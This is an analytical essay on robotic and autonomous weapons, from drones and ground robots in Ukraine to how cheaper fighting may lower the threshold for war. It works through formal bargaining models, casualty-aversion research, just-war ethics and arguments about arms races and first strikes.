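# Robotic Forces Against Human Soldiers: Cheap Autonomous Weapons, the Threshold for War and Strategic Stability

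## What robotic forces are and what is in dispute

Robotic forces are armed machines that operate in the air, on land and at sea with no person on board. A person steers them remotely, or software does some of the steering and aiming. According to Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, more than ninety militaries and armed groups had drones by 2016, and almost a dozen had armed ones. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed how many drones were used and what they targeted. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, attributed roughly 70 to 80 percent of battlefield casualties in that war to drones. Since late 2024, Ukraine has also sent armed, uncrewed ground vehicles against Russian infantry.

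Scholars and officers disagree about the effects of robotic forces. An army that can attack without exposing its own soldiers might attack more often. It might also keep its conflicts smaller, because when it loses a machine, it has no dead to avenge. Cheap machines might help weak states hold off strong ones, or help strong states overpower weak ones.

### The machines

Small attack drones are the most numerous robotic weapons. The most common type is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a light aircraft with several rotors and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and flies the drone into the target.

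Ground robots, which armies call uncrewed ground vehicles or UGVs, are small wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry supplies, wounded soldiers, explosives or a gun. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes one Ukrainian type as a little green wagon with 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives. Ground robots can carry much larger charges than small drones and hold a gun steadier, but they are slower and easier to see. Most last about a day before the battery dies or the enemy destroys them. Their most common jobs are still hauling supplies and evacuating the wounded, so counts of "robot missions" usually include missions that are not attacks.

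One-way attack drones fly much farther and destroy themselves on impact. Russia launches its Geran model at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine's Hornet is a loitering munition, meaning it can search an area for a target before diving. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) cites an analyst who puts its range at over 100 miles. Ukraine has recently used it more against supply vehicles and roads than against soldiers in trenches.

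### Remote operation and autonomy

A person steers and fires a remotely operated weapon from a distance. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which Just Security quotes, is almost the same as the one the International Committee of the Red Cross uses in a position paper, ICRC (2026). The ICRC adds that because sensor readings and a general target profile trigger the strike, the user cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

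Many weapons fall somewhere in between. With a semi-autonomous weapon, such as the American AMRAAM air-to-air missile, a person picks the target and the missile guides itself to it. Specialists call this having a human "in the loop". An operator-supervised weapon has a human "on the loop" who can stop it. The rapid-fire guns that protect warships have such a mode for when more missiles arrive than a crew can handle. Horowitz considers Israel's Harpy, which loiters until it detects a certain type of radar, arguably autonomous already. Remotely operated platforms can also have autonomous functions, and the Department of Defense directive that sets American policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers these too. Klare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (2019) treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

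People still do most of the aiming against infantry. The military analyst Mick Ryan notes in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* that the vehicles needed human operators in the December 2024 attack near the village of Lyptsi, an early assault with dozens of ground robots and drones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only about 10,000, or 0.5%, definitely used AI guidance.

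Autonomy is growing in two functions, navigation and the last stretch of an attack drone's flight. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* describes a vehicle that drove nearly 20 kilometers without operator input, along a route that soldiers had first scanned with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. In an attack drone's last stretch, typically the final 100 to 1,000 meters, jamming often cuts the radio link. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, software that takes over at this point raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from between five and ten to fewer than two.

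Sources disagree on whether autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that AI was improving particular functions but found no fully autonomous systems (*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*). A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used the phrase "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. By contrast, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls such weapons "already a reality" in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*.

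Some of this gap comes from differences in dates. By May 2026, analysts were describing Hornets that Ukraine launches toward a rough area, where they find and track military targets themselves. Much of the rest comes from vocabulary. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks it is too early to talk of fully autonomous weapons, but describes a drone that searches for and identifies its target alone after an operator guides it to an area. If nobody approves the strike, that drone meets the ICRC's definition. Ukraine's forces have no official definition and use "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably, CSIS notes, so a news report of an "autonomous" assault may describe robots with a human driver. Attacking trucks is also different from attacking people. In August 2026, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC warned that the world was "dangerously close"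 to machines targeting humans autonomously, which implies that this had not yet happened (Al-Monitor (2026)).

A remotely operated robot already keeps the attacker's soldiers out of the enemy's trench, so the argument over autonomy matters less to their safety than its prominence suggests. Autonomy lets a machine keep fighting after it loses its radio link, and it could let one operator manage many machines. It also makes the result harder to predict. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

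### Three claims that need separate answers

Debates about robotic forces often conflate three claims. One is that the threshold for using force falls when a leader's own soldiers stay out of danger, so that leaders order attacks with less at stake. Horowitz records a "nervousness" that drones already make war too "easy" for political leaders, and adds that artillery and crewed aircraft raised similar fears.

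Another dispute is over whether robotic forces make escalation more or less likely. Escalation is the growth of a conflict in intensity, in area or in the kinds of target attacked. Klare imagines robotic vessels closing in on a submarine that carries nuclear missiles, whose captain might fire the missiles rather than lose them. The opposing view is that fights that begin between machines stay small because neither government has to answer for any deaths.

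The remaining claim is that robotic forces shift the balance of power. Klare reports that, according to naval analysts, the price of one modern destroyer might buy hundreds of robotic vessels, and losing a dozen of them in battle would matter far less than losing the destroyer. This does not settle who benefits, because a rich state can also buy more of the cheap machines.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. If a government sends drones over a border every month and this never leads to war, its threshold for using force is lower but there has been no escalation. A small state that can defend itself with cheap machines may gain power and therefore be attacked less often. Cheaper fighting also doesn't necessarily lead to more fighting. The bargaining model of war compares fighting with the settlements both sides could accept, and in this model a state's lower costs also change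 what its rival will concede.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first or to race to arm. The term comes from nuclear strategy, and its users have never agreed on what it means. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) lists three usages, taken from the American arms negotiator Edward Warner. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, a broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest is peaceful relations in general. New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, the text of a speech, calls the narrow sense the most common among nuclear specialists. Both parts of that sense, the incentives to strike first and to build more weapons, also apply to other kinds of weapons.

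*Crisis stability* exists when neither side feels pressed to strike first out of fear that the other is about to. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 that if striking first brings a real advantage, the fear of being attacked gives each side a reason to attack first. Acton gives an example of this fear from the 1969 border crisis between China and the Soviet Union. On October 18, the Chinese defense minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he believed a Soviet attack was imminent. An alert protects weapons, but the other side can read it as preparation for an attack.

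*Arms-race stability* exists when neither side sees a reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of the same fear. It failed in 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a limited long-range nuclear force until he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike. He then sent missiles to Cuba and approved a major build-up. Acton treats the two parts as one phenomenon on different timescales, because a frightened state changes its forces within hours in a crisis and over years in an arms race.

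Acton's definition covers only fear of nuclear attack, though he insists that analysts must count conventional weapons able to destroy nuclear forces. Robotic forces could be among those weapons. They could also create a non-nuclear version of the problem if the side that launches its machines first gains a large advantage. A lower threshold for using force is a separate issue, because a leader who orders a raid expecting few losses is not acting from fear of being hit first. No defender of the concept claims that weapons can cause a war without an existing quarrel.

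### Casualty aversion

The claim about leaders' readiness to fight rests on casualty aversion, the tendency of publics and leaders to oppose military action that may kill their own soldiers. The classic evidence is political scientist John Mueller's 1973 study of American opinion during the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Norpoth (2012) summarizes Mueller as finding that rising American casualties turned the public against both wars, quickly in the case of Korea. Norpoth adds that casualties threaten politicians' hold on office, and that in more fragile societies the discontent may turn on the regime itself.

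Mueller related support to the logarithm of cumulative casualties, roughly

support = *a* − *b* × log(casualties),

where *a* and *b* are constants that fit the polls. On this curve the rise from 100 to 1,000 casualties costs as much support as the rise from 1,000 to 10,000. In a passage on Iraq that Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq* quotes, Mueller explains the shape: a war quickly loses its reluctant supporters, and then the decline slows as only a harder core remains. If that is right, machines that take the place of the first soldiers to die would spare a government the steepest part of the fall. But the formula has no value at zero casualties, and both wars killed tens of thousands of Americans, so it is a poor guide to opinion about a war in which almost nobody on one's own side dies.

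In *War, casualties, and public opinion*, Gartner and Segura accept that casualties matter but object to measuring them with a running total, which they argue misses the effect of recent losses.

Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler dissent more deeply in *Success Matters* (2005), which reanalyzed existing polls and ran new ones during the Iraq war. They found that tolerance for American deaths depends most on whether people expect the war to succeed, and also on whether they think it is right. *Paying the Human Costs of War* (Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, 2009) extends the argument to wars from Korea to Iraq, holding that the public will accept heavy casualties if it expects victory but withdraw its support over light ones if it expects failure.

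On the first account, the death toll drives public opinion, so replacing soldiers with machines would loosen the limits opinion places on a leader in any war. On the second, expected success drives opinion, so the machines would help mainly by making victory look more likely. They would still matter in wars whose success is in doubt, where even a few deaths might otherwise end public support. The claim about robots also assumes that opinion about a war affects a leader's decision to start one. Neither account tests that assumption, and both rest on American polls.

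### Who loses people and who loses property

Three pairings are possible when soldiers and robots meet.

| Pairing | First side loses | Second side loses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers against soldiers | People | People | Infantry combat in the Korean War |
| Robots against soldiers | Property | People | Ukrainian ground robots with explosives attacking a Russian trench |
| Robots against robots | Property | Property | An FPV drone ambushing a ground robot |

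When robots fight soldiers, the two sides' losses differ in kind as well as in size, which affects each of the three claims. Casualty aversion restrains only the side that still has people in the fight, so any fall in the threshold for using force should appear on the side with the machines. Escalation is harder to predict. A government that loses a robot can choose not to respond, but one that loses soldiers has as much reason to retaliate as ever, and if the machines' owner has no infantry within reach, it may attack operators, factories or cities. Predictions that robotic fights will stay small may therefore hold only when both sides use machines.

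Robotic forces matter to the balance of power because an army can replace lost robots from a factory but must replace lost soldiers from its country's population. Mykola Zinkevych, a Ukrainian officer who commanded a robotic assault in 2025, told reporters that "it is better to throw in metal than people". Ukraine has more reason than Russia to think so because it is outnumbered.

The asymmetry is rarely complete. Deccan Herald notes that after robots clear a trench, soldiers still have to come up to hold it, or at least to change the batteries. According to a Reuters report carried by Mint, infantry remain essential for many tasks because the robots' mobility and production are limited. Operators are also targets, and Ryan describes Ukrainian robots going after Russian drone control centers. Each of the three pairings describes a single encounter, and when both armies have robots, a unit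 may go through all three in a day.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on the threshold for using force comes from formal theory, survey experiments and statistical studies. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions and which of them a conclusion depends on, but it cannot show that leaders behave as assumed. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a story, such as a raid by drones or by troops, so they can attribute differences in answers to the change in the story. But the answers measure only what citizens say about an invented case. Statistical studies examine real decisions by many governments, but causes are hard to establish. For example, a state may buy armed drones because it already expects to fight.

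Wargames and past crises provide the most direct evidence on escalation. In a wargame, researchers can present the same incident to several teams of officers or officials, changing only whether a crew died, and record their reasoning. However, the players know that nobody has actually been killed. Governments in past crises faced real consequences, but there are few such cases, and they differ in many ways besides whether a crew was present.

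Combat records and cost figures provide evidence about the balance of power. Combat records show what machines have done, but they are biased toward success because armies publish the assaults that worked and Ukraine is openly looking for partners and buyers. They cannot show whether robots made anyone more willing to start the war in which they were used. Cost figures show how many machines each side can afford, but not how many it would need to win. Legal texts record which limits states have accepted and which they still dispute; judging whether governments keep to those limits requires the other evidence.

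## What theory says about cheaper fighting and the likelihood of war

In the bargaining model, war happens only when two sides fail to reach a settlement. The idea that cheaper fighting means more fighting overlooks this because it treats war as one side's decision. Fearon (1995) set out the standard version of the model in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starting from the puzzle that wars recur even though they destroy lives and property. Most wars end in some settlement, and if the two sides had agreed on it before fighting, both would have kept what the war destroyed. An explanation of a war must therefore show what kept the two sides from making a deal beforehand, as well as why an attack looked profitable.

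### The bargaining range

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a strip of territory. A settlement gives A the share *x* and B the rest, 1 − *x*. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A the amount *cA* and B the amount *cB*, whoever wins. On average, then,

A's value for war = *p* − *cA*

B's value for war = 1 − *p* − *cB*

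A prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *cA* to war. B prefers peace when 1 − *x* is greater than 1 − *p* − *cB*, which means when *x* is less than *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore prefer every settlement between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB* to war. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, so it exists whenever fighting has any cost.

Suppose the odds are even (*p* = 0.5) and war would cost each side 0.2. Both sides then prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between 0.3 and 0.7. Now A replaces many of its soldiers with robots, and its cost falls to 0.05. The range shrinks to 0.45 to 0.7, because A will no longer accept a share between 0.3 and 0.45. If each side knows the other's costs, there is still no war, since both still prefer any settlement within the new range. But A can demand more. If the two sides always settle at the middle of the range,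 A's share rises from 0.5 to 0.575.

The costs in this model are fractions of the prize, which links them to the threshold for using force. A war that would cost a state $2 billion has a cost of 0.2 in a dispute over $10 billion and 0.8 in a dispute over $2.5 billion. If machines cut the cost of the war to $500 million, the fraction in the smaller dispute also falls to 0.2, and a leader has as much reason to fight over it as over the larger one at the original cost.

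Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and rational leaders know that it exists even when their estimates of it differ. Second, leaders do not enjoy gambling, so they like getting half the prize for sure at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the two sides can divide the prize in any proportion, if necessary with side payments.

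A narrower bargaining range matters when one of these conditions may not hold. Suppose that geography allows only two borders, one giving A 0.4 of the territory and the other 0.8. Before A had robots, both sides preferred the first border to war. Once A has them, it prefers war to the first border, and B still prefers war to the second. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because states can add money or other issues to a deal. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize cannot be divided. Powell puts more emphasis on large, rapid shifts in power, which can leave a state unable to promise credibly that it will keep a deal. Such shifts are related to arms races and first strikes.

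### When A does not know B's costs

A more common obstacle is that a government knows its own willingness to fight better than its rival does. Fearon models this with two states, A and B. A makes a single final demand for a share *x* of what is in dispute, or seizes that share, and B either gives way or fights. A knows each side's odds of winning but not B's cost of fighting.

Suppose A believes that B's cost could equally well be any number between 0 and *C*. Let *d* stand for how far A's demand exceeds *p*, so that *x* = *p* + *d*. B fights if its cost is less than *d*, and the probability of that is *d*/*C*. If B gives way, A gets *p* + *d*. If B fights, A gets *p* − *cA*, which is worse by *d* + *cA*. A's average result is therefore

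*p* + *d* − (*d*/*C*) × (*d* + *cA*)

Asking for slightly more raises the second term, *d*, but also makes it likelier that B fights. The best demand is where these two effects balance. Setting the derivative with respect to *d* to zero gives 1 − (2*d* + *cA*)/*C* = 0, so

*d* = (*C* − *cA*)/2

and the chance of war, *d*/*C*, is

(*C* − *cA*)/(2*C*)

This holds if *cA* is less than *C* and the demand does not exceed the whole prize. If *cA* is greater than *C*, A has too much to lose and asks only for *p*, which B always accepts.

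The table applies the formula to four cases with even odds. When *C* is 0.4, B's average cost is 0.2, the same as A's before A has robots.

| Who has robots | A's cost | Highest possible cost for B | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% |
| Only A | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.675 | 44% |
| Both sides | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 25% |
| Only B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0% |

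In this model, cheaper fighting raises the chance of war only when it is one-sided and favors A, the state making demands. The chance of war depends on the ratio of *cA* to *C*, so if both sides' costs fall in the same proportion, it returns to 25 percent. If only the defender's costs fall, A becomes more cautious. The odds of winning, *p*, do not affect the chance of war, because a state whose machines make it stronger demands more and its rival, knowing the odds, concedes more. Even if war cost A nothing, the chance of war would rise only to 50 percent.

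Those percentages depend on the assumption that all of B's possible costs are equally likely, but the direction of the effect does not. Fearon proves that for a broad class of probability distributions, a lower cost for A either raises A's demand or leaves it unchanged. The single final demand is a stronger assumption, because real governments make counteroffers and B could tell A what it would fight over. But Fearon shows that talk alone changes nothing in this model, because a B that fears war has every reason to claim that it does not. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

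A third state can also change the result. *First They Came for the Others* (2026) models an attacker, a first victim and a bystander who must decide whether to help resist. If attacking is expensive, the bystander may conclude that the attacker has a particular quarrel with the victim and stay out. Above a certain cost, the attacker can therefore attack its victims one at a time, so raising the cost past that point may make an attack more likely. By the same reasoning, a state that raids its neighbors with cheap robots looks as if it might raid anyone, which could unite the neighbors against it. This effect appears only around one level of cost, and on either side of that level cheaper attacks are still more likely.

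### Leaders who escape the costs

Both models treat a state as one person who bears the costs of war and enjoys its gains. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who take the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. The economists Jackson and Morelli focus on such leaders in *Political Bias and War* (2007). They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the costs. A ruler who would get 10 percent of the gains and bear 5 percent of the costs has a bias of 2. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1, and a politician who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

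Take two equally rich countries with even odds of winning. A war costs each of them a fraction *k* of its wealth, and the winner takes a fraction *g* of the loser's. Without any payment to keep the peace, a leader wants war if

bias > 1 + 2*k*/*g*

Both sides know everything in this model, so no one fights by mistake, and the threatened country can offer a payment to avoid war. Suppose its leader is unbiased and the other leader has a bias of 2, which means counting gains double. With even odds, the unbiased leader expects to win as much as to lose, and so would pay at most *k*, the cost of fighting, to avoid war. The biased leader values that payment at 2*k* and expects *g*/2 − *k* from a war, and so accepts the payment only if 2*k* is at least *g*/2 − *k*, or *k* is at least a sixth of *g*.

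If a war costs each country 8 percent of its wealth and the winner takes 20 percent of the loser's, *k*/*g* is 0.4. The biased leader wants war but will accept money instead if the two sides can make an enforceable deal. If robots cut the cost to 2 percent, *k*/*g* is 0.1, and the other side will not pay enough to prevent war. Costs fall equally for both countries in this example, and in Fearon's model equal cuts left the chance of war unchanged. A world in which everyone has robots is therefore less reassuring if some leaders do not share their countries' losses.

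Robots might also increase the bias itself. A leader's main personal cost in a war may be blame for dead soldiers, while the public also bears taxes, lost trade and retaliation. Machines that remove the deaths would then cut the leader's costs by a larger proportion than the country's. This argument extends Jackson and Morelli's model, which they do not apply to weapons, and it depends on how voters judge leaders for losses other than deaths. They also find that a country may gain from choosing a somewhat biased leader, because rivals pay more to keep that leader from fighting.

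### Why uncrewed weapons appeal to democracies

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens would be very cautious about starting a war if they had to fight it and pay for it. Many later scholars took this to mean that democracies are peaceful by nature. Sauer and Schörnig (2012), in *Killer drones*, point out that this caution depends on weighing costs, so it can change when the costs do. They write that democracies have the same interests and values in peace and war: saving money, protecting their own soldiers and obeying the laws of war. Uncrewed weapons appear to serve all three. They are supposed to be cheaper than crewed aircraft, they keep pilots out of danger, and they can watch a target for hours before striking with a small warhead.

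Public tolerance for casualties is lowest in "wars of choice", where the country's survival is not at stake. Leaders in such wars fear what Sauer and Schörnig call the casualty trap, in which deaths mount without visible progress and the government stops operations before achieving its aim. Leaders with drones have less reason to fear this and may support missions they would otherwise consider too risky. Sauer and Schörnig give the example of Libya in 2011, when lawyers for the Obama administration argued that the American campaign did not need authorization from Congress, partly because no ground troops took part and no Americans were at risk. If that argument holds, replacing soldiers with machines weakens a formal check on the decision to fight as well as the public's reluctance.

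Sauer and Schörnig support the link to democracy with a 2011 count in which 24 of the 34 countries with medium or heavy drones were democracies. They acknowledge that democracies are also richer, but doubt that wealth and technology explain everything. The count is now weaker evidence that democracies are especially drawn to drones, since Russia uses attack drones on an enormous scale. Their argument about the threshold doesn't depend on the count, because it applies to any leader whom casualties would hurt politically, and such leaders exist in many kinds of regime.

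They also expect the advantages to fade. Rivals can copy proven designs for less than it cost to invent them, and by 2010 China was already showing around 25 drone models at arms shows. One American Predator or Reaper needed as many as 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and to process its images. Opponents who cannot reach the soldiers may attack civilians instead. Democracies may therefore fight more often and still not get the savings or safety that made the machines attractive.

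Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, apply a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. They grant for the sake of argument that these weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than soldiers do, but contend that human losses are what keep endless war from being politically feasible for an aggressor. Machines would make small clashes between states of similar strength easier to start, and some could grow. A state invading a much weaker country would face less protest at home. They expect the danger to increase as the weapons improve, because the restraint weakens as machines replace soldiers more completely.

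This mechanism would persist even if a person had to approve every strike, because remotely operated weapons also keep soldiers off the battlefield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore recommend that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield, working with machines. They argue that the mechanism exists but do not test it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents the effect as closer to settled, stating that studies suggest countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems. Testing that claim requires survey experiments and statistical analysis.

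Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that more frequent wars could outweigh the lives that machines save in each one. If robots cut the deaths per war to a quarter, wars would have to become more than four times as frequent before total deaths rose. In the worked example above, A's cost falls to a quarter while the chance of war rises only 1.75 times. A's expected loss, the chance of war multiplied by its cost, drops from 0.05 to about 0.02, which A's government would see as an improvement if it counted only its own dead. But B's expected loss triples, from about 0.013 to 0.038, because it fights more often and over larger demands. If one can add the two sides' losses together, the total hardly changes, but B now bears most of it.

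### Longer wars and different targets

Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, examines what happens after the fighting starts. He concludes that conflicts will become more frequent but less decisive to the extent that machines make fighting cheaper. He also concludes that automation will give ground forces new importance and weaken the inhibition against attacking civilians.

States learn by fighting who is stronger and how much each is willing to suffer, and a war can end when both sides see this. A battle between robots shows which side has better robots but much less about willingness to suffer, because losing a machine hurts little. A state that sends only machines may also be doing so because it cares little about the outcome. A weaker opponent therefore has a reason to hold out. Gartzke expects long, low-level contests in which neither side suffers enough to give in.

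Gartzke is less certain about how often conflict will occur than his summary suggests. If one side's machines are clearly unbeatable, the other may concede without a fight, just as states with less resolve avoided issues that might provoke the United States in the years after the 1991 Gulf War. He also writes that automation should mainly relocate conflict, bringing peace to some places and fighting to others that used to be marginal. This is compatible with his summary if cheap force makes minor disputes worth fighting over while settling some larger ones in advance. More small clashes would therefore not by themselves show that the world had become more warlike.

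Gartzke's second conclusion is that cheap ground robots could take over patrols and guard duty, which might make it worthwhile again to hold territory for its resources or to deny it to a rival. Bombers and submarines cannot control a crowd, so holding down a hostile population takes many soldiers. He considers this labor cost one reason why colonial empires ended and conquest lost its appeal. A government could also use the same robots against its own citizens, though he calls this idea highly speculative. Ground robots are still used mostly for transport, which fits poorly with the prospect of easier conquest.

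The third conclusion is that when machines replace soldiers, the weaker side looks for people to attack away from the battlefield, among the machines' owner's leaders, supply workers, allies or general population. Destroying replaceable machines does their owner little harm. Gartzke cites Somalia in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu led President Clinton to withdraw US forces. An opponent that learns from such cases but finds no soldiers to attack may turn to bombing and terrorism.

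When both sides use robots, a similar problem arises when the battle ends. The loser has no machines left but few dead, and it can build more machines instead of surrendering. The winner may then attack its factories. If the loser still refuses to surrender, the winner must either accept modest terms or hurt people. Gartzke compares this to the Second World War, when Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid another slaughter of infantry. The bombers could not hit military targets reliably, and the two governments gradually turned to bombing cities.

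That parallel supports only part of the claim. Allied bombers attacked cities while millions of soldiers were still fighting on the ground, so a lack of human targets at the front cannot explain the decision to bomb cities. The bombs' poor accuracy explains more of it, and modern drones are far more accurate. Drone operators are also targets, as in Ukraine, so Gartzke's prediction is more plausible when they work from another continent than when they sit a few kilometers behind the trenches.

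### The duty to spare one's own soldiers

Many military ethicists would object that an army has no right to expose its soldiers to danger just to make its government more reluctant to go to war. Bradley Jay Strawser made the best-known version of this argument in a 2010 article, later reprinted in a collection as *Moral Predators* (2014). His principle of unnecessary risk holds that anyone who orders a person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to a deadly risk that does not help achieve it, so a commander must send a drone if it can do the job as well and as justly as a pilot. Strawser did not consider the distance between drone operators and their targets new. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him describing a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

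The principle applies to a *good* goal and holds only when other things are equal. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) observes that the obligation to keep soldiers out of danger seems less compelling when they are pursuing an unjust goal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry most about unjust wars. Other critics dispute that other things are equal even in a just war. Hall reports Jai Galliott's argument that drone warfare violates proportionality, the requirement that harm not be excessive for the goal.

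Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that autonomous weapons are permissible if they redistribute the risks of war fairly, and that some will. Gartzke's third conclusion describes an unfair redistribution, in which one side's soldiers become safer and civilians on both sides become the targets.

Strawser's duty and the fear of a lower threshold concern different decisions. Strawser's case is strong when a commander in a war already under way must choose between sending a person and sending a machine. The commander's duty doesn't settle the earlier choice of whether a state should build a force that lets it fight without risk. The duty and the fear of a lower threshold conflict over the proposal to require many soldiers on the battlefield. Strawser's principle allows the risk to those soldiers if they do something machines cannot, such as dealing with civilians,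 but forbids it if they are there only so that their possible deaths will restrain politicians. Someone who accepts that objection can still support other restraints, such as requiring the legislature to approve attacks by machines as it would attacks by troops.

### Interventions that fear of casualties prevents

A lower threshold is harmful only if the additional uses of force are bad. Fear of casualties also stops governments from using force to protect people. The usual example is Rwanda, where the genocide began six months after American soldiers were killed in Mogadishu, and the United States did not send troops to stop it. Sauer and Schörnig mention in a note that uncrewed weapons might help states meet their "responsibility to protect" foreign populations, but they do not develop the point, and they stress that the same option invites aggression.

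The bargaining model allows for this benefit. If A is a state that threatens to intervene and B is a regime attacking its own people, A can demand more when it expects to lose less by fighting, and B may stop without a war. Machines could also make an intervention less harmful. During the air war over Yugoslavia, NATO pilots stayed high to avoid antiaircraft fire and so bombed less accurately, whereas a drone can fly low. But stopping a massacre usually requires someone to guard villages and separate armed men from their victims. Robots that can destroy a truck or a trench cannot yet do much of that, so for now they help a government punish a regime more than they help it protect civilians.

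### Costs other than lives

Robots remove only some of the losses a state suffers in war. In Fearon's model, *cA* includes everything A would lose by fighting. In a war between modern states, that includes money, equipment, trade and damage at home. Gartzke notes that losing industries and information systems would hurt a society deeply even if nobody died. He also lists other restraints, including a state's reputation, international law and the chance that other states will unite against it.

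The estimate depends heavily on the size of that remainder. The worked example assumed that robots cut A's cost from 0.2 to 0.05, which raised the chance of war from 25 to 44 percent. Suppose instead that soldiers' lives make up only half of the 0.2 and that robots save all of them. A's cost then falls to 0.1, and the chance of war rises to 37.5 percent. If B is also likely to respond with attacks on A's cities that would cost A another 0.1, A's total returns to 0.2 and the chance of war returns to 25 percent, but only if A's leaders expect those attacks when they make their demand.

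## What theory says about arms races, first strikes and threats made with machines

Besides making fighting cheaper, robotic forces could make rivals more afraid of each other. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, make the fullest case that autonomous weapons would weaken both crisis stability and arms-race stability. Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, the political scientist who co-wrote *Killer drones*, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article ends with a call for a ban. Horowitz took up the same problem in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. His GovAI talk on the article, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, centers on the weapons' ability to act faster than people can and their owners' reduced control over them. No two armies have yet faced each other with large autonomous forces, so the arguments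 rest on military history and on what civilian software has done.

### Copying and racing

Altmann and Sauer expect an arms race because the software that makes a weapon autonomous is easy to copy and steal. While a nuclear weapon requires ore, centrifuges and a large state program, which tells other governments what to block, an autonomous weapon uses parts that civilian firms already sell. The price of lidar, the laser sensor that driverless cars use to detect their surroundings, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. Once a leading state fields a weapon that works, others can follow, and each hurries because it does not know how far its rivals have got.

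States may also race to give up human control of their weapons, because an army that waits for a person to approve each shot is slower than one that does not. Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events move faster than people can react. He conceded that a rival might delegate more, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Each side could end up with weapons it trusts less than those it would have chosen without a rival.

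Smaller wars may speed this up by showing which weapons work. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) think such wars are likely to accelerate military competition in AI, though "likely" applies to the direction of the effect, not its size. They point to a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge. They add that the danger of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favor attack or defense.

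Easy copying also weakens the argument. If a rival can match a new weapon within months, no state need fear falling behind for good. The risky period is the short one before the rival catches up, when the leader may be tempted to use an advantage it expects to lose. Hardware, factories and trained crews also spread more slowly than code. Altmann and Sauer count only ten countries developing remotely operated armed drones in 2016, up from two in 2001. Rivals also don't always respond in kind. RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis* (2020) predicted that Russia would invest in other capabilities instead of matching American autonomous weapons. Russia has since built huge numbers of attack drones, but people still steer most of them.

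### Striking before the machines are launched

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. In 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 small drones, of a type that fighter jets can release in flight. Altmann and Sauer argue that swarms give an advantage to whoever attacks first because they put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, cost little and can overwhelm a defense from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these features would be new by itself, and that leaders do not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap.

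Michael Carl Haas, a researcher at ETH Zurich, warns in The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that autonomous machines may be easy to destroy in storage and very hard to destroy once active. An opponent therefore has a reason to attack them before they are activated. Their owner knows this and has a reason to activate them early, which gives the opponent a reason to activate its own.

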